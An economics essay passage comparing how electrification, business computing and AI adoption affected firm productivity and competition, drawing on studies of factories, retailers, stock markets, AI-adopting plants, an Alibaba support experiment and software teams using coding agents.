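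The two accounts still differ on how much old factories held back the change. County totals cannot settle this, because a quick gain near a hydroelectric plant could have come from old factories that changed or, as David's account predicts, from new ones that opened there. A 10% advantage for some industries by 1920 also fits with a much larger national surge afterwards, once unit drive had spread.

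The first kind of delay should not affect AI agents, since companies can rent them anywhere. The second kind could be worse than it was for electricity. A factory building wears out, and its owner must then decide what to build next. David pointed out in 1990, according to the online summary of his article, that a company's data and procedures do not wear out, so time alone never forces anyone to redesign them.

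### Did the late electrifiers close?

No one can say how many American factories closed because they electrified late. The census forms used in the steam study stop at 1880, and the next surviving set covers 1929 to 1935. Damron explains that the forms in between no longer exist. Factories began using electric motors in about 1883, and by 1929 motors supplied 78% of their power, so the missing forms cover almost the whole switch to electricity. The published totals survive, but they don't show whether the factories that closed were the ones still running on steam.

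In North Carolina's reports, cotton mills that electrified increased their output by about 14% relative to mills that did not. If two mills had started with equal sales and only one electrified, their shares would have moved from 50–50 to about 53–47. That loss would not have been enough to put a healthy mill out of business. The 14% figure leaves out mills that closed, so it may understate the losses of mills that did not electrify.

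Damron gives no figures on closures. His mill records might allow an estimate, but a factory's name can disappear from the reports without the factory having closed. In his data on other industries, one factory appears as "Jug Town" in 1915 and as "W. M. Penland" in 1918, and he could match the two entries only because other sources describe the factory.

Many established factories switched to electricity. Among 1,140 factories traced from 1915 to 1920, the share using it rose from 24% to 36%, which means at least 16% of those without it adopted it within five years. By comparison, only about 12% of surviving water mills switched to steam during the 1870s. The traced factories were probably more stable than most, but old factories seem to have adopted electricity more readily than old mills adopted steam.

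It is harder to tell whether late electrification caused the best-known decline, that of the Massachusetts cotton industry. In 1929 the state's mills bought 41% of their power as electricity, compared with 77% in North Carolina, and Massachusetts's older industry was losing ground to the South. Electricity cannot have started that shift, because the industry began moving south in the 1880s, before any cotton mill ran entirely on electricity. The figures also leave out mills that generated their own electricity.

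Britain's experience shows that late adopters can catch up in using a technology without matching the early adopters' productivity growth. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this speed to Britain's ability to import a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. They suspect the gap arose because American companies had more experience of managing expensive labour and more high-school graduates to hire.

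Some factories bought motors but never reorganised. Devine found that a number of older plants still used one motor to turn their old line shafts long after new plants had abandoned the method, and a shoe factory in Maine did so until 1962.

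## Who gained and who lost when businesses took up computers?

Paul David wrote about electric motors partly to explain a puzzle about computers. Between 1977 and 1989, American service companies multiplied their computer spending per office worker, but output per worker barely changed. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* (2000) reviews the work of economists who then began to compare individual companies and found that some were gaining a good deal.

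If competition favours companies that adopt a technology early, the history of business computing should show five things. Early and heavy users would pull ahead, other companies would struggle to copy them, sales would shift to the better companies, that shift would account for most productivity growth, and new companies would replace old ones. No single study of computing covers all five.

### Returns that took years

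In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994 and compared growth in each company's stock of computers with the growth in output that its workers and other capital could not explain. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large.

Computers lost value so quickly in those years that owning $1 million of them cost about $420,000 a year. A company with that many computers would therefore have gained about the same amount in yearly output in the short run, and up to $2.1 million a year in the long run. If the machines alone had earned the long-run amount, companies would have bought more of them until the return fell. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that the long-run figure also includes the return on other changes companies made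 over the same years, such as retraining staff and redesigning work, which company accounts rarely record as investment.

In an earlier version of the study (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt consider more mundane explanations. Errors in counting computers would hide their effect more in one-year comparisons than in seven-year ones, but the effect still grew with time under a method that corrects for such errors. Missing costs matter more, because software and technicians can cost five times as much as the hardware. Allowing for them cuts the long-run return from five times the cost to about 1.8 times, which is still more than computers should earn by themselves.

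Heavy users of computers may also have been better companies to begin with. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt allowed for lasting differences between companies, the measured effect of computers fell by about half. Another study in their review found that factories with advanced equipment had often been more productive before they bought it.

The evidence supports the claim that businesses using computers pulled ahead, though slowly and by less than a simple comparison suggests. It reveals little about who lost, because the researchers measured output, not market share. Some of the gains also went to customers. For example, when several banks install cash machines at the same time, none gains an advantage and their customers get most of the benefit.

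### Who makes the decisions

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for the missing investments directly by surveying about 400 large companies on who made decisions, how educated their staff were and how carefully they hired. Companies with more computers gave more authority to individuals and teams and had better-educated staff.

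Companies in the top half for both computers and decentralised work were about 5% more productive than companies in the top half for only one. We would expect this if each made the other more useful, as with the home insurer's agents and its new claims process. Some companies might have adopted both simply because their managers try every new idea, but that alone would not make the combination more productive, so the productivity figures make this explanation less likely. Unusually able managers could still explain both the choices and the results.

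Dostie and Jayaraman found a less consistent pattern in data on 6,542 workplaces, whereas Bresnahan and colleagues based their main estimates on about 250 companies. *Organizational redesign, information technologies and workplace productivity* reports large gains from computers, but reorganisation could either add to those gains or reduce them. The gains from reorganisation itself also depended on the industry.

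One case in *Beyond Computation* helps explain why companies found it difficult to combine computers with new ways of working. A large maker of medical products, called MacroMed in the study, bought computer-controlled machines to make a wider variety of goods. It stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines themselves. The results were disappointing, because workers still believed that a productive machine was one that never stopped to change products. That had been true of the old equipment, and the new machines were flexible enough for workers to run them in the old way.

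MacroMed eventually moved the new equipment to a separate site and staffed it with young employees who had few of the old habits. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Rivals could buy similar machines, but they would still have had to work out how to use them. This supports the expectation that copying is hard. It does not support the expectation that new companies replace old ones, because MacroMed was an established company that succeeded by starting afresh at a new site.

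### American owners in Europe

Output per hour in the United States grew by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006. In Europe, growth slowed from 2.3% to 1.4%. The gap arose mainly in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, although companies on both continents could buy computers at similar prices.

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, asked whether the American advantage came from the country or from how its companies were run. They compared establishments in Britain that had American, other foreign or British owners. If the advantage came from the country, American-owned shops and factories in Britain should not have had it.

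| Owner of the British establishment | Computer capital per worker, compared with industry average (2001) | Output per worker, compared with industry average (2001) | Extra productivity with twice the computer capital (1995–2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American multinational | 52% higher | 24% higher | 6.3% |
| Other multinational | 20% higher | 15% higher | 4.6% |
| British company | 16% lower | 10% lower | 4.3% |

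American-owned establishments had more computers and benefited more from them. The difference was concentrated in the industries that used computers heavily. Other foreign-owned establishments did no better with computers than British-owned ones, since the gap between 4.6% and 4.3% is too small to distinguish from chance.

American companies might have bought the establishments that already used computers best, so Bloom and colleagues compared establishments before and after takeovers. Before an American takeover, an establishment got no more from its computers than others about to be taken over. The advantage appeared only two to three years after the takeover, which suggests the new owners needed time to reorganise the work. The evidence is fairly thin, because the pre-takeover comparison rests on only 261 yearly records.

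To find out what the American owners did differently, the researchers interviewed managers by telephone, who did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers. American companies scored higher on "people management", which covered hiring, promoting and rewarding staff and dealing with poor performers. In data on 720 companies in seven European countries, computers were worth more to companies with higher people management scores. Once the researchers allowed for this, the American advantage in using computers fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Scores for other parts of management, such as setting targets, showed no such clear link. Bloom and colleagues roughly estimate that the American way of managing people explains about half the gap in productivity growth between the United States and Europe in the decade after 1995.

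This is the best evidence from computing that companies have lasting differences in their ability to reorganise. Any company could buy computers, but European companies did not catch up with American ones in ten years. The ability was not fixed, though, because an American owner could apparently bring it to a British workplace within about three years.

The study doesn't show that the others lost out in the market. If an American-owned company and a British one both doubled their computers, the American one's productivity would rise by about two percentage points more. Sales respond only weakly to productivity in the four rich countries that Dosi and colleagues studied, so that gap would hardly put the British company out of business.

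### The stock market of 1973 and 1974

Investors may have expected established companies to fare worse than they did. In 1972 the total value of companies on American stock markets exceeded GDP. By 1974 it had fallen to 0.45 of GDP, and the ratio stayed near that level for a decade. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that prices fell because investors saw that computers would change business and that established companies would resist them.

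A company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn in future. If they think its equipment and methods will soon be obsolete, the price falls at once, even if this year's profits are fine. The companies that will profit from the new technology may not yet be listed on the stock market. Microsoft, for example, listed only in 1986. The market as a whole can therefore lose value because of good news about technology, and regain it when the new companies list.

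*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that share prices fell most in industries that later used computers heavily, and that many service companies did worse than manufacturers. It also reports that companies already on the main stock markets in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise in the market's value from 1981 to 1996. From 1974 to 1982, shares in small companies did nearly four times as well as the S&P 500, which Jovanovic attributes to large companies' resistance to the new technology.

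The obvious rival explanation is the jump in oil prices in 1973. Jovanovic objects that oil was too small a part of most companies' costs, and that shares in industries that used a lot of oil fell no more than others. He also argues that more expensive oil should have hurt current profits more than future ones, which would have raised share prices relative to profits. Instead, the price investors paid for each dollar of yearly profit at S&P 500 companies fell from $19.50 in December 1972 to $7.50 two years later.

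That last argument is weak because it assumes that the damage from expensive oil was temporary. If investors expected it to slow the economy for many years, they would also have paid less for each dollar of current profit. Hobijn and Jovanovic consider two other possible explanations. One is a rise in market volatility, since investors pay less for shares when the future seems riskier. The other is a bubble, which would mean that prices in 1972 were too high. Hobijn and Jovanovic think that neither fits the facts as well as computers do.

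This explanation is also hard to test because it can fit two different dates. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) dated the market's loss of faith to the late 1960s. Hobijn and Jovanovic's later account requires investors to have foreseen the computer revolution by early 1973, when Intel had only just developed its second computer chip and affordable personal computers were up to two years away.

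Even if investors foresaw the change, they were too pessimistic about the old companies. Jovanovic reports that a wave of takeovers began in about 1980, and the threat of being taken over gave managers a reason to improve. Large companies' shares then did better than small companies' shares, and by 1990 their relative value was back to its 1968 level. Large companies had apparently adapted, although some of those that were large by 1990 were new.

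Jovanovic also followed companies that had joined the stock market before 1935. Their share of the market's value shrank by 2.2% a year until the early 1970s and by 3.4% a year after 1974. A group's share halves in about 31 years at the first rate and about 20 at the second. New companies gained on old ones faster in the computer age, as selection would predict, but the process took decades. The figures also mix different kinds of newcomer, because a company that had been in private hands for fifty years counts as new when it first sells shares to the public.

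### New shops, old chains

American retail in the 1990s, when shops were adopting computerised stock control and the industry was changing quickly, comes closest to what the selection argument predicts. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) used records of individual shops to study the industry's growth in labour productivity. They found that virtually all of it came from more productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed.

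By contrast, the manufacturers that Dosi and colleagues studied mostly improved from within. Much of the difference is probably because the retail study counts shops and theirs counts companies. According to an earlier version of the retail study (2002), much of the movement between shops took place inside the same company.

Shop records have the same weakness as electrification-era factory statistics, since a company that replaces one of its own sites adds one closure and one opening. Suppose a chain closes a shop where each worker sells $100,000 a year and opens one where each sells $150,000. The new shop's sales per worker are half as high again, but customers may not have switched to a different company.

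The retail study supports the expectation that productivity growth comes from the replacement of shops, but it is much weaker evidence that better companies replace worse ones. Some of the closures will have been independent shops that lost their customers to a chain, which is selection among companies. The published summaries don't separate these closures from the others. They also don't identify which shops used computers, so the link between computers and shop turnover is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

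Retailers, like the cotton mill owners of North Carolina, seem to have found it easier to build new sites around the new methods than to convert old ones. A chain that opens dozens of shops a year can change almost its whole business without reorganising any existing shop, but an insurer with a single claims department can't do this as easily.

Walmart was the biggest winner of the decade. Its computer systems helped it predict what shoppers would want, and it overtook older rivals such as Sears and Kmart. But it was not a new company, having opened its first shop in 1962.

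### Leaders that stopped losing their places

In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) found that leading companies in American industries became easier to displace from about 1970, and that this trend reversed sharply after 2000. They measured how often one of the four companies with the highest sales in each narrowly defined industry dropped out of the top four. They also counted how often a lower-ranked company leapt into it, as Michel explains in a summary of the paper. The rate of displacement rose and fell in the same way among the 100 largest companies.

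According to EnterpriseAM, Bessen told *MIT Technology Review* that a leading company's chance of losing its place within four years had fallen from over 20% to around 10%. If that chance stayed constant, about a third of leaders would keep their place for 20 years at the old rate, and nearly 60% at the new one. In banking, the four-year rate fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s, according to Bessen (2023), while the four largest banks' share of the market rose from 14% in 1997 to 20%. These figures measure how secure leaders are, not how likely companies in general are to survive, because falling out of the top four is much less serious than closing.

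Bessen and colleagues link the reversal to software that large companies developed for their own use. Anyone could buy a personal computer or a packaged program, and these helped small companies challenge large ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review of the earlier period even found that companies became smaller on average in industries that invested more in computers. But rivals can't buy a system that a company builds for itself. They would have to copy its software, large amounts of data, special hardware and new ways of organising work.

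Software of this kind helps a company manage complexity. A large Walmart stocks about 140,000 different products and adjusts its stock as demand changes. Big banks use each customer's transactions to decide how much credit to offer. A startup with a better product than the market leader's may still fail to grow because it has no system for selling a wide range of products to many kinds of customers.

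### Did software cause it?

Leading companies have more money than others, so their secure position may be the reason they buy more software. *Declining Industrial Disruption*, a summary of research by Bessen, Denk and colleagues, reports that the relationship appears to be causal and that software accounts for most of the decline in displacement of leading companies. The researchers also examined mergers, economies of scale, research spending and lobbying. When displacement fell, the gaps between the leaders and the next tier of companies in these areas had not changed, but the gap in software had grown greatly.

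Bessen also told Quartz, in *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to*, that the top companies' investments reduce their own risk of being displaced. This doesn't show that software explains the wider loss of dynamism in the American economy. The movement of workers from shrinking companies to growing ones has been falling since the late 1980s, according to the IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024). The decline began over a decade before the top companies' spending on software soared, when those companies were still becoming easier to displace. The IMF article lists information technology as one of four broad explanations, which could all be partly true.

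High profit margins are not good evidence that a leading company will keep its place. Economists often read rising margins as a sign that leaders face less competition, and the IMF article reports that the average markup of listed American companies (the amount by which price exceeds cost) rose from about 20% in 1980 to 60%. But Bessen and colleagues found that leaders were more likely to lose their places in industries with higher markups. High margins may attract challengers, or they may go to companies that have recently overtaken a rival.

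Software spending by some companies may also discourage spending by others. Bessen and Wang (2024), in *The Intangible Divide*, used confidential census records for about a decade up to 2018. A few hundred companies accounted for over 90% of the growth in investment in software and research, and most companies recorded none in a given year. Companies invested significantly less when their rivals invested more. A change in tax rules let the researchers test cause and effect for research spending, and they found that rivals' spending plausibly reduced a company's own. They had no equivalent test for software.

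Their explanation is that a company's investment becomes obsolete sooner when a rival invests too. Suppose a new system costs $1 million and would earn $300,000 a year. If it stays useful for five years, it earns $1.5 million and is worth building. If a large rival overtakes it after three years, it earns only $900,000, which is less than it cost. The smaller company is therefore right not to build it, while the large one is right to go ahead because its rivals are less likely to overtake it.

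This causes lasting differences between companies even without bad management, and it could apply to AI agents. The price of software dropped by about 5.4% a year relative to buildings, yet the share of companies investing in it fell. A company that can now build its own systems cheaply with agents might still decide against it if a larger rival can do the same on a bigger scale. Leaders can narrow the gap if they sell access to their systems. Amazon did this with its internal computer systems, and Bessen cites research finding that such services help productive small companies grow.

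Since 2000, the effects of computing have only partly matched the selection argument. Leaders in software gained sales and rivals had trouble copying them, as the argument predicts, but new companies became less likely to replace old ones, which contradicts it. The companies that benefited were often already large.

The losers have not necessarily disappeared either. Between 2013 and 2018, Walmart advertised 4,131 jobs for software developers, while the discount chain Dollar General advertised 18. Dollar General stocks at most 12,000 products in a shop, and a comparison of grocery prices found Walmart cheaper. But Dollar General has many more shops, especially in small rural towns, and many customers are closer to one of them than to a Walmart.

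## Do companies that adopt AI early perform better so far?

The evidence on early AI adopters is much thinner than the decades of records economists had on companies that bought computers, because companies have had generative AI only since late 2022 and useful agents for less than two years. The boldest claims come from consultancies. In *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025), the consulting firm BCG reported that companies it rated "future-built" for AI had 1.7 times the revenue growth and 1.6 times the operating margin of laggards. Their three-year shareholder return (dividends plus the rise in the share price) was 3.6 times as high.

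### The consultancies' figures

BCG surveyed 1,250 executives and scored their companies on 41 capabilities, rating 5% as future-built and 60% as laggards. The capabilities covered outcomes as well as strategy, technology and staff, and BCG describes future-built companies as ones that consistently generate substantial value from AI. BCG therefore counted companies as leaders partly because they were doing well.

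Companies that are already doing well also tend to adopt AI first. Yotzov and colleagues matched their British survey to company accounts and found that larger, better-paying and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, as were firms whose productivity had been growing faster. Suppose one group of companies was already increasing its revenue by 17% a year and another by 10%. If only the first group then adopted AI, and it had no effect, a survey would still find that AI users had 1.7 times the revenue growth of non-users.

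The executives in BCG's survey also reported their own success, and those who had spent the most on AI had the most reason to call it a success. BCG sells advice on AI, and its announcement presents the leaders' methods as a playbook for the other 95%. Other surveys report much weaker results. Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, cites a figure from the consultancy McKinsey that only 37% of organisations see any effect of AI on operating profit. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, cites the research firm Gartner's finding that only 3% of organisations say they have met their goals for productivity and savings.

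BCG has since acknowledged the limits of self-reported surveys. In 2026 its analysts scored more than 600 American public companies from the outside, by the AI tools they used, how widely they deployed them, and how many of their staff had AI jobs or skills. They compared each company's three-year shareholder return with those of others in its industry. Returns for the top 6% by AI score were 9.3 percentage points above the median, and returns for the laggards were 1.7 points below it.

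This gap is much smaller than the earlier one. If the median company returned 33% over the three years, the leaders would have returned about 42% and the laggards about 31%, a ratio of less than 1.4. If the gaps are yearly rather than three-year totals, the ratio is still only about 2.6.

The newer study has some points in its favour. The leaders' higher returns came from sales growth and wider margins, not from investors paying more for each dollar of profit, and their revenue per employee began to pull ahead only after late 2022. But the second tier of companies, which scored about as well as the leaders on tools and deployment, had returns only 0.6 points above the median. The leaders stood out for their AI staff, on which they scored nearly three times as high. BCG concludes that talent is decisive, but it is just as likely that companies with fast-growing sales can afford to hire more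 AI specialists.

### The J-curve

Early comparisons can also make a good investment look bad, because measured productivity may follow a J-curve, falling before it rises. This could happen when factories added motors to their old equipment. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the pattern in 2021 and found signs of it in American public companies' spending on software and research.

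One cause is investment that the accounts leave out. Suppose the home insurer has 100 staff who produce $10 million of output a year, or $100,000 each. For one year, ten of them stop handling claims and design the new claims process. The accounts show output of $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten have produced a working process that may be worth $1 million or more, which accountants do not count as output. If the process later helps the same 100 people produce $11 million, measured productivity rises to 10% above its starting level. Part of that rise is a return on the unrecorded investment, so the accounts overstate the later improvement just as they overstated the initial fall.

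The other cause is real disruption, and the output lost to it is never recovered. The insurer may lose files while moving them to a new system, run the old and new processes side by side for months, and pay the wrong amounts while staff learn to check the agent.

Uncounted investment and disruption both cost the insurer cash, but only disruption affects its customers. If the dip is mostly disruption, some of them may leave, and an insurer with small reserves could close before the gains arrive.

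### Predictive AI in American factories

The most detailed evidence for the J-curve in individual companies comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson worked with the Census Bureau to add questions on AI to a 2021 survey of factories, and linked the answers from about 28,500 plants to their production records. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, using a separate survey that asked about AI use in 2017.

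All of this evidence concerns predictive AI, meaning software that learns from data to spot defects in photographs, forecast sales or estimate when a machine will break down. The surveys predate ChatGPT and today's agents. Even in 2021, only 23% of plants used any AI.

In the raw comparison, plants with one standard deviation more AI use had 10% more value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. A standard deviation is a measure of the typical distance from the average. The table shows how that advantage changed as the researchers allowed for more of the other differences between plants.

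| Differences allowed for (each row adds to those above) | Value added with one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Other data-analysis tools | 10% higher |
| Computers and cloud services | 8% higher |
| Number of employees, industry, energy use, belonging to a larger company | 0.6% higher (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Management practices, staff education, type of production, age | 0.3% lower (not distinguishable from zero) |
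| Buildings and machinery | 1.33% lower |

Most of the apparent benefit of AI disappeared once the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry. The last row compares plants with similar numbers of workers and amounts of equipment, so it shows a difference in total factor productivity.

Even the 1.33% loss could be an underestimate, because plants that expected the most from AI were probably the first to adopt it. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much AI a plant uses but should not affect its productivity in any other way. Their variable was whether managers said a lack of AI expertise had held back their use of AI. About 12% said it had, and the other plants used slightly more AI. By this method, one standard deviation more AI lowered total factor productivity by about 44% and yearly profit by about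 $11 million, as much as the average plant earned.

The 44% figure applies only to plants that adopted AI because expertise was not an obstacle and would not have adopted it otherwise. These plants made up about 3% of the total. They were more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants, but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised, so their AI probably had less data to learn from. Plants that would have adopted AI in any case probably did better.

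The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. Plants whose managers did not name expertise used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI than the others and produced about 6% less per worker. The method attributes the whole 6% to AI, then multiplies it by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. If part of the gap in output has another cause, the method multiplies that part too. For example, managers who did not name expertise include those who saw no use for AI, and they may run weaker plants.

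The researchers allowed for management practices and education. They also checked workshops that make goods to order and companies with a single plant, where the answer about expertise did not predict AI use, and found that it did not predict productivity either, which is reassuring. The evidence that plants using AI lost productivity is fairly good, but the evidence that they lost as much as 44% is weaker.

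### What the older plants stopped doing

Uncounted investment cannot explain all the changes at these plants. Those that adopted more AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues take the half-finished goods as a sign of real disruption, since many American factories work hard to keep such stocks low.

The losses were almost entirely at older plants. Total factor productivity fell by an estimated 68% at plants more than 25 years old, while the estimated change at younger plants was indistinguishable from zero. Older plants that adopted AI also dropped management practices that had served them well. In particular, shop-floor staff became less likely to review performance figures or know the production targets.

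Such practices collect knowledge that managers do not have. At an American car plant that other economists had studied, workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and engineers used the notes to improve the production line. A manager who installs software to predict breakdowns may remove the whiteboards as unnecessary, and lose what workers wrote about other problems.

McElheran and colleagues combined the fall in management scores with earlier research on how much good management raises productivity. They estimate that the dropped practices alone lowered productivity by 29% to 32%, roughly half of the loss at older plants. The figure is rough because it multiplies two uncertain estimates. If it is even partly right, some of the loss was avoidable, and managers who keep the old practices while they install AI should lose less productivity.

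A company may also lose less than its plants that adopt AI. Using a similar method, the researchers estimate that when some of a company's plants adopted AI, output per worker rose by about 40% at its other plants. This estimate is as hard to believe as the 44% loss, for the same reasons. But if AI in one plant helps the others, large companies have an advantage that single-plant firms lack.

### Later growth among the survivors

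Records of whole firms show faster growth after the dip. Between 2012 and 2017, each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% less value added for the same staff and equipment. From 2017 to 2021, each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017 was associated with an extra 0.8 percentage points of employment growth, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. It was also associated with an extra 0.5 points of growth in sales and 0.3 points in sales per worker.

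These gains are small compared with the earlier loss, so the average early adopter had probably not recovered its lost productivity by 2021. The data end too soon to show whether or when it did.

From 2012 to 2017, the estimated effect of AI on value added was positive for firms younger than about 13 years and negative for older ones. One standard deviation more AI was associated with a gain of about 3% at a five-year-old firm and a loss of about 4% at a fifty-year-old one. Firms trying to expand into new markets also lost less than the rest, but firms competing on low cost did not.

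All the growth figures leave out firms that closed before 2021. This matters a great deal for the selection argument, because early adopters as a group can lose market share even if the surviving ones grow faster. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI and 100 do not, and each sells $1 million a year. Over four years, 20 of the adopters close and the other 80 grow by 10%. Among the non-adopters, 10 close and the other 90 do not grow. The surviving adopters have grown 10 percentage points faster than the surviving non-adopters, but the adopters as a group now sell $88 million a year and the non-adopters $90 million.

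McElheran and colleagues do not report how many adopters closed, but they warn that the later gains are probably somewhat overstated. The gains could also be understated if AI helped some weak firms stay open, because those firms would lower the survivors' average.

The J-curve therefore complicates the claim that competition will remove slow adopters. For several years, early adopters may be more likely to close than other companies, as steam mills were compared with water mills. Those that survive may have had more money to get through the dip, rather than being better at reorganising.

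### A gain in Europe

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found a gain rather than a loss. Using records of more than 12,000 companies in the European Union and the United States, they estimated that AI adoption raised the labour productivity of European companies by 4%. To separate the effect of AI from the quality of the companies, they assigned each European company the adoption rate of similar American companies, which the European company's own management could not have influenced.

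This method works only if the two groups share nothing else that affects productivity. If an industry was booming in both the US and Europe, American companies in it might have bought more AI while European ones became more productive for reasons unrelated to AI.

The gain also came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment and software, so total factor productivity may not have risen at all. The gains were mostly in medium and large companies, and investment in software, data and training mattered. The American study covered many smaller manufacturers, and its largest losses were at plants with little digital experience, which may explain part of the disagreement.

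### Company results since ChatGPT

No study of generative AI is equivalent to the Census study yet. Chatterji and colleagues know which public companies bought OpenAI's product, but they leave its effect on output to future work. The experiment with 515 startups found higher revenue, but it compared two groups that both used AI.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 89% of executives said that AI had not changed their company's sales per employee over the past three years. The average reported gain across all respondents was 0.29%. If all of it came from the 11% who had noticed an effect, their companies gained about 2.6% on average.

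The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25%. Their sales forecasts have been accurate, but they have had much more practice at those. The answers cover machine learning, robots and image generation as well as chatbots, and are already out of date for agents. If the length of task that agents can finish has kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it has grown about sevenfold since January.

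Public companies' annual reports show a different pattern for profit. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read the reports that large American companies file with their regulator, in which false statements are illegal. The model scored each company from 1 (no sign of AI use) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and operations). In 2025, 21% of the companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022.

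Net profit margins followed a J-curve as companies moved from no adoption to deep adoption, and companies in the top two levels had higher margins. Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, but BCG found that revenue per employee grew faster at the companies it classed as leaders. Yu and colleagues say that their results do not show cause and effect.

One reason for caution is that two thirds of the companies with high scores are technology firms. Since 2023, the top score has gone to all but one (Apple) of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large technology companies. Another member, Nvidia, makes much of its profit by selling AI chips to other companies, so its high margins are very weak evidence of whether a bank or a supermarket would gain from using AI.

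Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest growth in jobs. The researchers found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment.

### Why a faster task may not improve a company's results

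Experiments on single tasks show much larger productivity gains than company records do. According to a review in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026) summarises research showing that the gains shrink at each step from the task to the job, the organisation and the whole economy. Programmers with AI tools write more than three times as much code, for example, but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. Only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI, and only 6% get at least 5% of their profits from it. Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, commissioned the Productivity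 Institute's research.

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, shows how a gain can shrink. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 recently hired customer-service workers who answer messages about refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These workers could send each suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it.

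Workers with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster. But this step took only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so even identifying every problem instantly would have shortened chats by less than 8%. Chats became 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds. Workers also used the suggestions in only about 29% of their chats. The researchers estimate that using them in every chat would have shortened chats by about 4%.

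Customers' average rating rose slightly, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but their problems were no more likely to be solved. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, both before and during the experiment. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba had not changed its rules about what workers could offer. If a worker can't approve a refund, the assistant can help her refuse it more quickly and politely, but the customer will probably come back.

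The assistant made the best workers worse, which a company that looked only at the average would have missed. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest initial ratings, but fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. More of the top group's customers also came back with the same problem. These workers handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they seem to have spent longer in other chats before returning to each customer.

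These effects are too small to show up in a company's accounts. If customer service is 2% of a company's costs and an assistant makes it 1% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.02%. A full reorganisation like the home insurer's could save far more, but Alibaba's experiment did not change the process.

### Software teams with agents

The assistant at Alibaba only made suggestions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes in its review of the research that most of the best-known experiments also tested such tools. These experiments include the studies that found gains of about 14% in customer support and 26% in programming. Their results don't show what happens when a system does the whole task, and nearly all the evidence on that comes from software.

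In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its programmers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each got into the product per month. The company placed no limit on their use of AI tools, mainly the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

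The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers estimated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues in the same months. By this more cautious measure, AI multiplied output by 1.46. Some of the remaining increase may also be due to AI, for example through better models that reached everyone at once.

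The developers who adopted AI first were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues. Companies that adopt AI early are also more productive beforehand.

AI also raised output much more in new code. The gain was 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Part of the difference may be due to the more modern technology used in the newer repositories. The same agents could help a startup, whose code is all new, much more than a bank, whose code may be mostly old. Old factories that adopted predictive AI were at a similar disadvantage.

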